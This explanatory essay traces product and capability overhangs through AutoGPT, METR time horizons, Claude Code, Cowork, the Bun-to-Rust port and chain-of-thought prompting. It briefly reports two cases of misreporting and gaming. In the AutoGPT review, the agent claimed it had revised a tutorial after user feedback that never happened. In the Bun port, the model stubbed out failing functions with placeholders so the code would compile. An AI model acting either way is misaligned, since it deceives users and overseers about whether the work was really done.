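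The result is strong evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the study had so few people that the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. A slightly larger share of the Copilot group finished, but the difference could easily be chance. The server never had to handle real network traffic, and writing one like it is a standard exercise with many examples in public code. Peng and colleagues, several of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, did not study code quality beyond the twelve tests, or how people work together on a large existing program. Later trials found smaller gains. For example, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reported a speed increase of roughly 21% in a trial inside a company.

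The trial also compared Copilot with no AI at all, so it didn't measure how much of the gain came from Copilot's design. For that, Peng and colleagues would have needed another group of programmers who used the same model through a plain text box.

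## AutoGPT in 2023: a product idea that arrived before the model could support it

AutoGPT is a free program that runs a language model in a loop, so the model works towards a goal without a person writing each prompt. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small company Significant Gravitas, posted it on GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, released a similar program called BabyAGI three days later.

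Both programs were harnesses for existing models, and Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, written that April, notes that neither involved training a new one. GPT-4 mostly wasn't good enough to run them well, and a model that was came more than a year later. This was the reverse of a product overhang, as with TabNine. If GPT-4 had been good enough, the programs would have ended a product overhang within weeks of its release.

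### How the loop worked

Nakajima had seen people ask ChatGPT to act as the co-founder of a start-up, and he wanted to automate the whole exchange, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the first task from its list and looks up the results of related earlier tasks.
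2. It sends the model the objective, the task and those results, and the model writes an answer.
3. It stores the answer in a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning.
4. It asks the model to add new tasks in light of the answer and to put the list in order of priority.

The database served as memory because the standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once. Nakajima's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code and could not act on the model's answers. If a task was to email a supplier, the model could write the email but the program couldn't send it. Other developers soon added the ability to take such actions.

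AutoGPT was much larger, with about 7,300 lines of code. It could search the web, read and write files, run code and start other agents. At each step the model wrote its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then named a command for the program to run. By default the program waited for the user's approval, but the user could approve the next hundred steps at once or let it run indefinitely.

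AutoGPT caught programmers' attention immediately, collecting 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). It passed 100,000 on 21 April, more than the programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had 12,000, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. A star is only a bookmark and takes one click, so these figures measure curiosity rather than use. Still, the idea of an agent already existed, and the public had heard of it.

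### What users found

A Tom's Hardware reviewer asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company. The job took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The three pages included made-up facts about the company, and the privacy policy listed kinds of data the company might collect, although the reviewer had specified that it collected none. When he asked for a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT wrote that it would test a draft on some users. About ten seconds later, it wrote that it had improved the text in response to their feedback, although no users had seen the draft.

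BabyAGI had trouble keeping to its own task list. When the reviewer asked for five tutorials, it wrote the first, changed the whole list, and started again at number one. It never stopped by itself, and it sometimes returned to a topic it had already covered.

Xiao, who worked at the AI company Jina AI, collected reports of AutoGPT getting stuck in loops all night. He also estimated that a small task cost $14.40, assuming about 50 steps that each used the full 8,000-token window. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so a step with 80% input cost 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288. The estimate is probably too high for many tasks, since not every step fills the window, but users also paid for failed runs.

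Some of these faults came from the harness. AutoGPT couldn't ask the user questions about the job, so it made up the missing details. BabyAGI had the model rewrite the task list after every task, and the model could lose the list each time. Xiao blamed both the small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at dividing a problem into parts. Latent Space was very enthusiastic about agents, but it noted that researchers had called planning a notable weakness of GPT-4, and it expected reliable agents to need better models.

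Most users had given up on both programs by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). In its account, GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes complete a few of them. But the model would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it, and become more confused as it continued.

### How small errors add up

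An agent is more likely to fail on a job with more steps, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a single mistake ruins a job of *n* steps, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p* to the power of *n*.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

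A model that is right 95% of the time makes a good chatbot, because a person reads each answer and can reject the bad ones. In a loop of 50 steps, where every step must be right, the same model finishes about one job in 13. At Xiao's $14.40 a run, each completed job costs about $187, even if the user can tell at once which runs have failed.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time can finish a job of about 14 steps half the time. At 99% reliability the job can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible job ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, for language models in general, slowing gains on single steps can still produce large gains in the length of the tasks they complete. An agent product may therefore seem hopeless for several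 generations of models and then become useful quite quickly.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. In practice, one mistake often leads to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models on a task that needed no reasoning, because the researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The models still became less accurate as the task went on, and they were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier output contained mistakes.

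Understanding AI explains this with an experiment by Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his own driving. Because he drove well, the training data had many examples from the middle of the road and hardly any from the edge. Once the network drifted a little, it had few examples to imitate, so it steered badly and drifted further. Early language models also learned mainly by imitation, from documents that rarely show a writer many steps into a task that has gone wrong.

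An agent can finish more jobs if it repairs its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of its steps, but detects and repairs a fraction *r* of those before they do any harm, its effective reliability per step is 1 − *e*(1 − *r*). With 5% errors and no repairs, it finishes 36% of 20-step jobs. If it repairs half its errors, it finishes 60%. If it repairs four in five, it finishes 82%, the same as an agent that gets 99% of steps right without repairs. (This ignores the extra steps that repairs take.) AutoGPT's written self-criticism was an attempt to raise *r*, but in the reviewer's tests the model wrote criticisms of its work and then left the errors in.

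An agent's ability to fix its errors depends on the harness as well as the model. A programming agent that can run its code gets an error message when the code fails, but an agent that writes a company's privacy policy gets no such signal. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a bad early plan leaves fewer ways to recover as the run continues, because later steps depend on it.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It suggests that long runs may instead tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. For someone buying an agent, that could be worse than a steady decline in reliability, because a run that has gone well so far gives little assurance about the rest.

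### Tests of GPT-4 as an agent

Two benchmarks from 2023 measured these failures more systematically than reviewers could. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop and a forum, and wrote 812 tasks for them. The best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

*GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, has 466 questions that are simple for a person with a web browser but take several steps to answer. People got 92% right, and GPT-4 got 15% when a person chose suitable plugins (add-on tools) for it. *GAIA* also tested AutoGPT running on GPT-4. AutoGPT answered about 14% of the easiest questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4 without tools and 30% for GPT-4 with the chosen plugins. On questions of medium difficulty, AutoGPT scored below 1%, worse than GPT-4 without tools.

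AutoGPT's harness was poor even by the standards of 2023, and a better one could have got more out of GPT-4. Even with a person selecting its tools, though, GPT-4 answered only about a tenth of the medium-difficulty questions and none of the hardest. There may have been a small overhang for short tasks, but not for the long, unsupervised projects that had made AutoGPT famous.

### METR's time horizon

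METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has tracked the improvement since then with a measure called the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a task takes a person and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a person. The agent itself may take much more or less time.

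METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In March 2026, METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20% after fixing its calculations. In May 2026, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in about three years.

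METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks longer than that, and it is running out of them. The figure for Mythos is best read as a lower bound.

GPT-4's 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes explains much of what AutoGPT's users saw. If the chance of failure per minute of work were constant, a model with that horizon would finish a 20-minute task about 2% of the time, and a web designer would surely need more than 20 minutes to make three decent pages. Under the same assumption, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR's fitted curves may not follow this rule, but a user who can't check the work should still expect a much shorter usable horizon than the published one.

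### The agent products that followed

Cognition, a start-up, announced Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer that would take on whole programming jobs. Three researchers at Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on three. The researchers found it hard to predict which tasks would work. This was one small team's experience, but it resembles the reports on AutoGPT nearly two years earlier.

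In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf. It ran on a model trained with reinforcement learning to work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI reported that it completed 58% of the WebArena tasks, about four times GPT-4's share. In February, OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report. OpenAI reported that it scored 67% on GAIA.

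Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing a task, so the model practices in situations its own mistakes have created. Ross's driver lacked this practice. Understanding AI dates the first agents that could consistently complete complex jobs to the second half of 2024, at least fifteen months after AutoGPT, and attributes much of the progress to this kind of training.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent. Its scores were better, but The Information reported that its weekly users fell from about four million soon after launch to fewer than one million within months.

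Use of agents at work was also still low. An October 2026 column in The National cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but the use of agents was in single digits in almost every function. The columnist concludes that companies are failing to use abilities they already have, which would be an adoption overhang. The figures are equally consistent with managers having tried agents and found them too unreliable.

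Programming is the main exception. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex possibly the most important technology of the moment, and an enormous source of revenue. Coding agents probably work well partly because they can use tests to catch many of their own mistakes, and programmers can check the finished code before using it. An agent that books a hotel may get no sign that it chose the wrong one until the customer complains.

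### Testing the diagnosis with a simpler loop

If GPT-4 was what held AutoGPT back, a simple loop should work well with a much better model. mini-SWE-agent comes close to testing this. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, wrote its core in about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the command line, and keeps running the model's commands until the model signals that it has finished. It has no separate task list, vector database or prioritising step.

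Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In August 2024, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, solved 33.2% with the best open-source harness then available.

The harness still matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) argues that an agent's quality depends on how the model and harness work together, and cites SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, which improved results without changing the model. The paper also describes how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors. A short loop may be enough for Opus 4.5 partly because its training covered work that Richards and Nakajima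 had tried to do with prompts. Running GPT-4 in mini-SWE-agent would give a cleaner comparison, though GPT-4's small context window would be a handicap.

The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, so Opus 4.5's 76.8% is an imprecise measure of its ability. But these flaws seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between its score and GPT-4o's.

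The history of Bolt.new, a tool that builds web applications from a description, supports the same diagnosis without relying on a benchmark. According to Understanding AI, Eric Simons, the chief executive of Bolt.new's maker, StackBlitz, said that his company tried to build something like it in early 2024 but found that the models' code was not accurate enough. His developers tested new models that came out in the middle of that year and decided they could now build the product. Simons credited the models for the change, though he had good reason to credit his own team's design.

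## How Claude Code was built on abilities that models already had

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began as a way for Boris Cherny to learn the company's API. He joined Anthropic in September 2024, about eighteen months after AutoGPT's release, and worked on a small team called Labs that was testing product ideas. The AI coding products of the time were code editors or extensions to them. Cherny instead wrote a chat program for the terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands, because he then didn't have to design an interface. He told Platformer that it took him a couple of days.

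Cherny then gave the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands in bash, a program for controlling a computer by typing. He picked bash because it was an example in Anthropic's documentation, according to Versolexis's transcript of his February 2026 podcast. The model used the tool to read a file. When Cherny asked what music he was listening to, the model looked up the song in his music player by writing a script in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications. He didn't know AppleScript and wouldn't have thought of answering the question with code.

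A chat window could have shown Cherny the same script, but he would have had to ask for it, copy it and run it himself. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so for small jobs like this there was a product overhang of about three months by the time he tried it. Anthropic had published the method, and researchers had already connected models to a command line in harnesses such as SWE-agent, so this wasn't an elicitation overhang. Cherny's claim that nobody had built the product is a little too strong, because Cognition had announced Devin six months before he joined Anthropic, although Devin was unreliable.

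### The loop, and how it differs from completion

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code that a company's invoices show the wrong date. Claude Code sends the model this message, along with a list of tools and standing instructions called the system prompt. The model first has Claude Code search the project for code that prints dates. It then reads one of the files found, changes a line and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message, revises its change and runs the tests again.

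With a completion tool such as the original Copilot, the programmer has to find the right file, put the cursor in the right place, run the code and work out what any error means. The agent loop gives those jobs to the model, which can then look for information the programmer didn't supply and see the results of its own mistakes.

Claude Code also needs a more reliable model than Copilot does, because a person may check only the finished change, after dozens of steps, rather than every suggestion. Cherny told Platformer in the spring of 2026 that a year and a half earlier, Claude Code could run for perhaps 30 seconds "before going off the rails". By the time of the interview, he had hundreds of agents running every night for five to twenty hours.

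### Use and revenue

Cherny gave the prototype to his team after about two days. The next day he found the engineer opposite him already writing code with it, and told him it wasn't ready. After a couple more months of work he released it to the whole company, and according to Platformer, 20% of Anthropic's engineers started using it on the first day. (Casey Newton, who wrote the article, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) At a review before the public launch, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, saw the chart of daily users and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it, which he wasn't. These engineers were expert users at a company that wanted to build coding tools, so their enthusiasm didn't guarantee that other programmers would share it.

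Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025 and more widely that May. The company said that the product's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $1 billion within six months of the May release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX's IPO Crown* reports that it had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts it at more than $14 billion in June but gives no source for that figure.

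Growth then slowed. Huxiu cites estimates by the data firm TickerTrends that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, grew 20.8%. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* says large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing staff to use in-house tools. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation.

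DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude Code harcamalarının getirisini ölçecek* cites Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. In its data, Claude Code and other tools that run on Anthropic's models account for almost a third of the code changes that programmers submit for review. So programmers wanted an agent of this kind. But most of the revenue came long after the prototype and depended on much newer models, so it isn't evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already do the work.

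### How much of the improvement came from new models

Cherny's accounts give good reason to doubt that it could. In the podcast he said the first version "couldn't code yet". He used it mainly to run Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and other engineers used it to manage servers. The first programming task they commonly used it for was writing tests, where a mistake did less harm. When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code. It has written all of his code since Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November.

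He told Platformer that the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do was "fancy autocomplete", but in the same answer he said the model was "totally capable" of things that no product let it do. These statements are compatible if they refer to different abilities. The model could already operate a computer by writing short commands, but no product let people use that ability. It could not yet write most of a professional programmer's code in any product.

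Models improved quickly in this period, as METR's time horizons show, but the harness also changed a lot. Cherny said in February 2026 that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old, so his personal figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise from 10% to 100%. However, Opus 4.5 did well in mini-SWE-agent, which is about as simple as Cherny's prototype, and this suggests that most of the rise came from newer models.

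The product overhang for small command-line jobs lasted about eight months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024 to Claude Code's in February 2025. This estimate is imprecise because Anthropic replaced the model in October 2024 with an improved version under the same name. Claude Code came out before models were good enough to write whole programs, so there was no overhang for that task.

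Cherny's experience may not be typical either. He told Platformer that coding is solved only for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple programs. The model still makes mistakes for customers with large, complicated programs, such as NASA. Even so, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to code across the company in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The second figure is a poor measure of productivity. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced an earlier eightfold rise in code output, it warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because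 counting lines rewards volume over quality.

### Building for the next model

Cherny's advice to build for the model of six months from now explains how Claude Code could be both a case of overhang and a product ahead of its model. He told the podcast that a company building for the next model will overtake one that builds for today's. He kept the terminal interface partly because he expected anything more elaborate to be out of date within six months.

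A general tool like bash suits this strategy because a program that lets the model run any command needs little redesign as models improve. People can use it for Git commands one year and whole features the next, whereas an editor built only to complete lines is limited to that task however good the model becomes. Users of the more general program get much of a better model's new ability on the day it arrives, so following Cherny's advice should make product overhangs shorter.

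Some features still have to wait. For example, Claude Code used to list every file that the model read, because it often read the wrong ones and the user had to catch the mistake. By early 2026 the model was usually on the right track, so Cherny's team replaced the list with a one-line summary. He thinks they couldn't have released this change six months earlier. (Users complained anyway, and the team added a setting to bring the details back.)

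The finance company Ramp has reached similar conclusions. Its chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a conversation with Cherny, that his engineers try to build for what will be possible in three to six months. They have repeatedly removed parts of their harnesses because the model no longer needed them. He adds that Ramp's products also have to work today, or the company wouldn't have a business.

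The main risk in Cherny's advice is that nobody knows in advance which abilities the next model will have. He says it wasn't obvious that models would become good enough at coding for Claude Code to succeed. AutoGPT also needed a better model, and most of its users had left before one arrived. Anthropic could afford to wait because it trains its own models and had plenty of other revenue. A start-up with nine months of funding might fail if the model it needs takes twelve months to arrive.

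### Cowork

Cowork is a better example of a product overhang. By late 2025, people were using Claude Code for tasks unrelated to programming. One person used it to monitor his tomato plants, another used it to recover wedding photographs from a damaged hard drive, and a third installed a terminal just to do their tax returns. Cherny calls this "latent demand", meaning that people are already trying to do something that a product can make easier.

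Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. It runs the same agent as Claude Code, but with a graphical interface in Anthropic's desktop app, so a user can drag in documents and describe the job in ordinary language. According to Cherny, one engineer built it in about ten days, using Claude Code to write all of the code.

Cowork needed no new model, so it passes the fixed-weights test. The agent could already do at least some of this work, as the tomato and tax return examples show, but most people who don't program would never open a terminal. Office workers would have had to learn a programmer's tool, so the gap was largely in the product, though it could also count as one of adoption because anyone could have installed Claude Code.

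Users who can't read commands needed safeguards as well as a new interface. An agent that can run any command can delete a folder of family photographs, and these users are unlikely to stop it. Anthropic therefore made Cowork run its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, and added protections against deleting files. Cherny said that about half of Anthropic's sales staff used Claude Code, but that some were switching to Cowork because the virtual machine made it safer.

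It is less clear how well Cowork does office work. Cherny's evidence is mostly anecdotal, like the trip with the $5,000 hotel, and he told Platformer that his team still had to work out how to make Cowork good for people who aren't engineers. The overhang was real for jobs where a user can easily check the result. Whether it was real for accounts or legal documents depends on an error rate that Cherny didn't give.

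The ten days are also short compared with the four or five months GitHub's team spent finding a good interface for Copilot. If agents can now write most of the software for a new product, the time between noticing an overhang and ending it should fall, although somebody still has to notice it.

### Did the old system prompt hold new models back?

An overhang can also arise inside an existing product if its instructions were written for a weaker model. Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Shihipar described this as "unhobbling" the model, because he thought Anthropic had been constraining it too much.

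One of his examples concerns comments, which are notes in code for human readers. The old prompt had the model write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as when complicated code needed a longer explanation. The new prompt has the model match the surrounding code. Shihipar also found that the old rules could conflict with users' requests, which made the model think harder about which instruction to follow. He said in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples in the prompt "tend to constrain" the newest models.

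Shihipar reported "no measurable loss" on Anthropic's coding evaluations with the shorter prompt. This is good evidence that the new models no longer needed most of the old instructions, and a shorter prompt costs less to process. But if the old prompt had been holding the models back, they should have scored higher without it. They apparently scored about the same, so the result is weak evidence of an overhang.

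The 80% figure probably also exaggerates how much guidance Anthropic removed, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. The instructions for reviewing and checking code went into separate files that the model loads when needed, and other instructions went into the descriptions of individual tools. The cut was still much larger than the one in September 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 in that update.

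An incident in April 2026 shows more clearly that a prompt can make a model perform worse. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction worsened the code that Claude Code wrote, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. It affected three models, so the cause was the harness, not new weights. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported that spring. The same kind of evaluation might therefore have missed a small loss or gain when Anthropic cut the prompt in July.

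### Porting Bun to Rust

Envisioning's glossary entry gives another example of product overhang, in which Opus 5 supposedly translated Bun, a large program, from one programming language to another in 11 days with "one prompt + steering". Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the translation, describes the work quite differently.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is an Anthropic employee. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs, but Sumner thought translating Bun into Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

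Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Gergely Orosz, who met Sumner, also names Fable in *The Pulse*. Lichtenberg, reporting a June talk in which Cherny said the port had taken six days, names the model as Opus 4.8, but Sumner's account is the better source because he did the work. Sumner finished in May, two months before Opus 5 came out.

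Sumner ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", a Claude Code feature that coordinates many agents, with about 64 copies of the model working at once at the peak. He first spent three hours discussing with the model how to translate each pattern in the Zig code, and had it write the results down as a guide. He then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner instructed them to assume that the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections. In one case, the reviewers caught code that the compiler had accepted but that freed memory while another part of the program was still using it.

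Sumner had to step in several times. Soon after he started on the full set of files, agents sharing the same folder began undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, the model replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. For most of the 11 days, he read the output himself and had the model adjust the workflows when something went wrong.

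The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. About 92% of the input tokens were text that the model had already processed. The new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files in it, so Anthropic was using the new version.

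This job suited an agent unusually well because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Lichtenberg warns businesses against drawing lessons from it, because Sumner is an elite programmer who knows Bun better than anyone.

The port is not an example of a product overhang, because Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5. But it suggests that the harness mattered, because Sumner says he would have had to write a harness himself without dynamic workflows. To measure how much it mattered, someone would have to run the same workflows with an older model and count how many of Bun's tests the resulting port passed.

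## Abilities found after release: from step-by-step prompts to new harnesses

Researchers can measure how much a prompt or harness improves performance by changing only that and keeping the model fixed. In the clearest early case, they added a few lines of worked arithmetic to the prompt.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working (five balls plus two cans of three makes 11), the model wrote out its own steps, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3 and then adding 6, and correctly answered 9.

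Wei and colleagues at Google called this chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of maths problems. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then sent all of this text back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that it would finish with a number.

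The table gives the share of problems solved, as Kojima and colleagues report. MultiArith and GSM8K are sets of multi-step word problems. The model text-davinci-002 is one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, and PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight ordinary examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
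| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.8% | 93.0% |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | 15.6% | 48.7% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Ordinary examples helped much less than the single sentence. A GPT-3 model with extra training on such problems and a second model to choose among its answers solved 55% of GSM8K, and PaLM with worked examples did slightly better. The gains were mostly on problems that need several steps. Kojima and colleagues found no improvement on the easiest arithmetic or on common-sense questions.

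### Why this counts as a latent ability

The added sentence contains no arithmetic and nothing about the problem, and the weights stayed the same. The model must already have been able to do the sums, but it did them reliably only when the text before its answer prompted it to write out the steps. The worked examples could in principle have taught it something, but Wei and colleagues had three people write them independently, and every version beat ordinary examples by a wide margin.

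They also tested several explanations of why the steps help. One was that a longer answer gives the model more computation, since a language model does roughly the same amount for each token. But when the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it did about as well as with no working. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the steps do more than remind the model of relevant facts. The model apparently needs to write out the intermediate results so it can use them for the next step.

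Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited from step-by-step prompts. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often did worse than they did without the steps. The ability to reason step by step therefore came from large-scale training, and the prompt brought it out.

It's harder to say how long the ability lay unused, but it was probably less than the twenty months between OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and Wei and colleagues' paper in January 2022. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) cites chain of thought as a discovery made long after GPT-3's development. But the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier method, "scratchpads", in which models also wrote down intermediate computations. The OpenAI models in these tests had also been through instruction tuning,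 which may have improved their reasoning, so their scores don't show what the original GPT-3 could do in 2020.

This was an elicitation overhang, however long it lasted. Anyone with an API account could have typed the sentence without a new product, but people didn't know it would work.

Developers later trained models to reason step by step without being asked. OpenAI trains its current models to write private reasoning messages before they reply or use a tool, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Guo and colleagues call this move from prompts and harnesses into the weights "internalisation". By the fixed-weights test, whatever the extra training adds is ordinary progress in models, even though the technique began as a prompt.

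### How much training a technique is worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such discoveries on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement.

Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* scores 40% on a test, and 55% with some new technique. Let *C′* be the amount of training that would produce a score of 55% without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. If it takes five times as much training to reach 55%, the gain is 5. (The definition assumes that both models make the best use of their training.)

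Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could usually give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

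They sorted the techniques into five types. The table shows one example of each type and how much it changed the cost of running the model.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent harness | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
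| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | More than 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Any extra training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so a fivefold increase would have brought it to $250 million, while 1% is $500,000. Because many more people can afford $500,000, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety margin when they decide whether to release a model.

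The size of a gain depends heavily on the test. One estimate found that OpenAI's InstructGPT training improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but brought no gain on many other tests. By contrast, a developer who spends five times as much on training usually gets a model that is better at most things.

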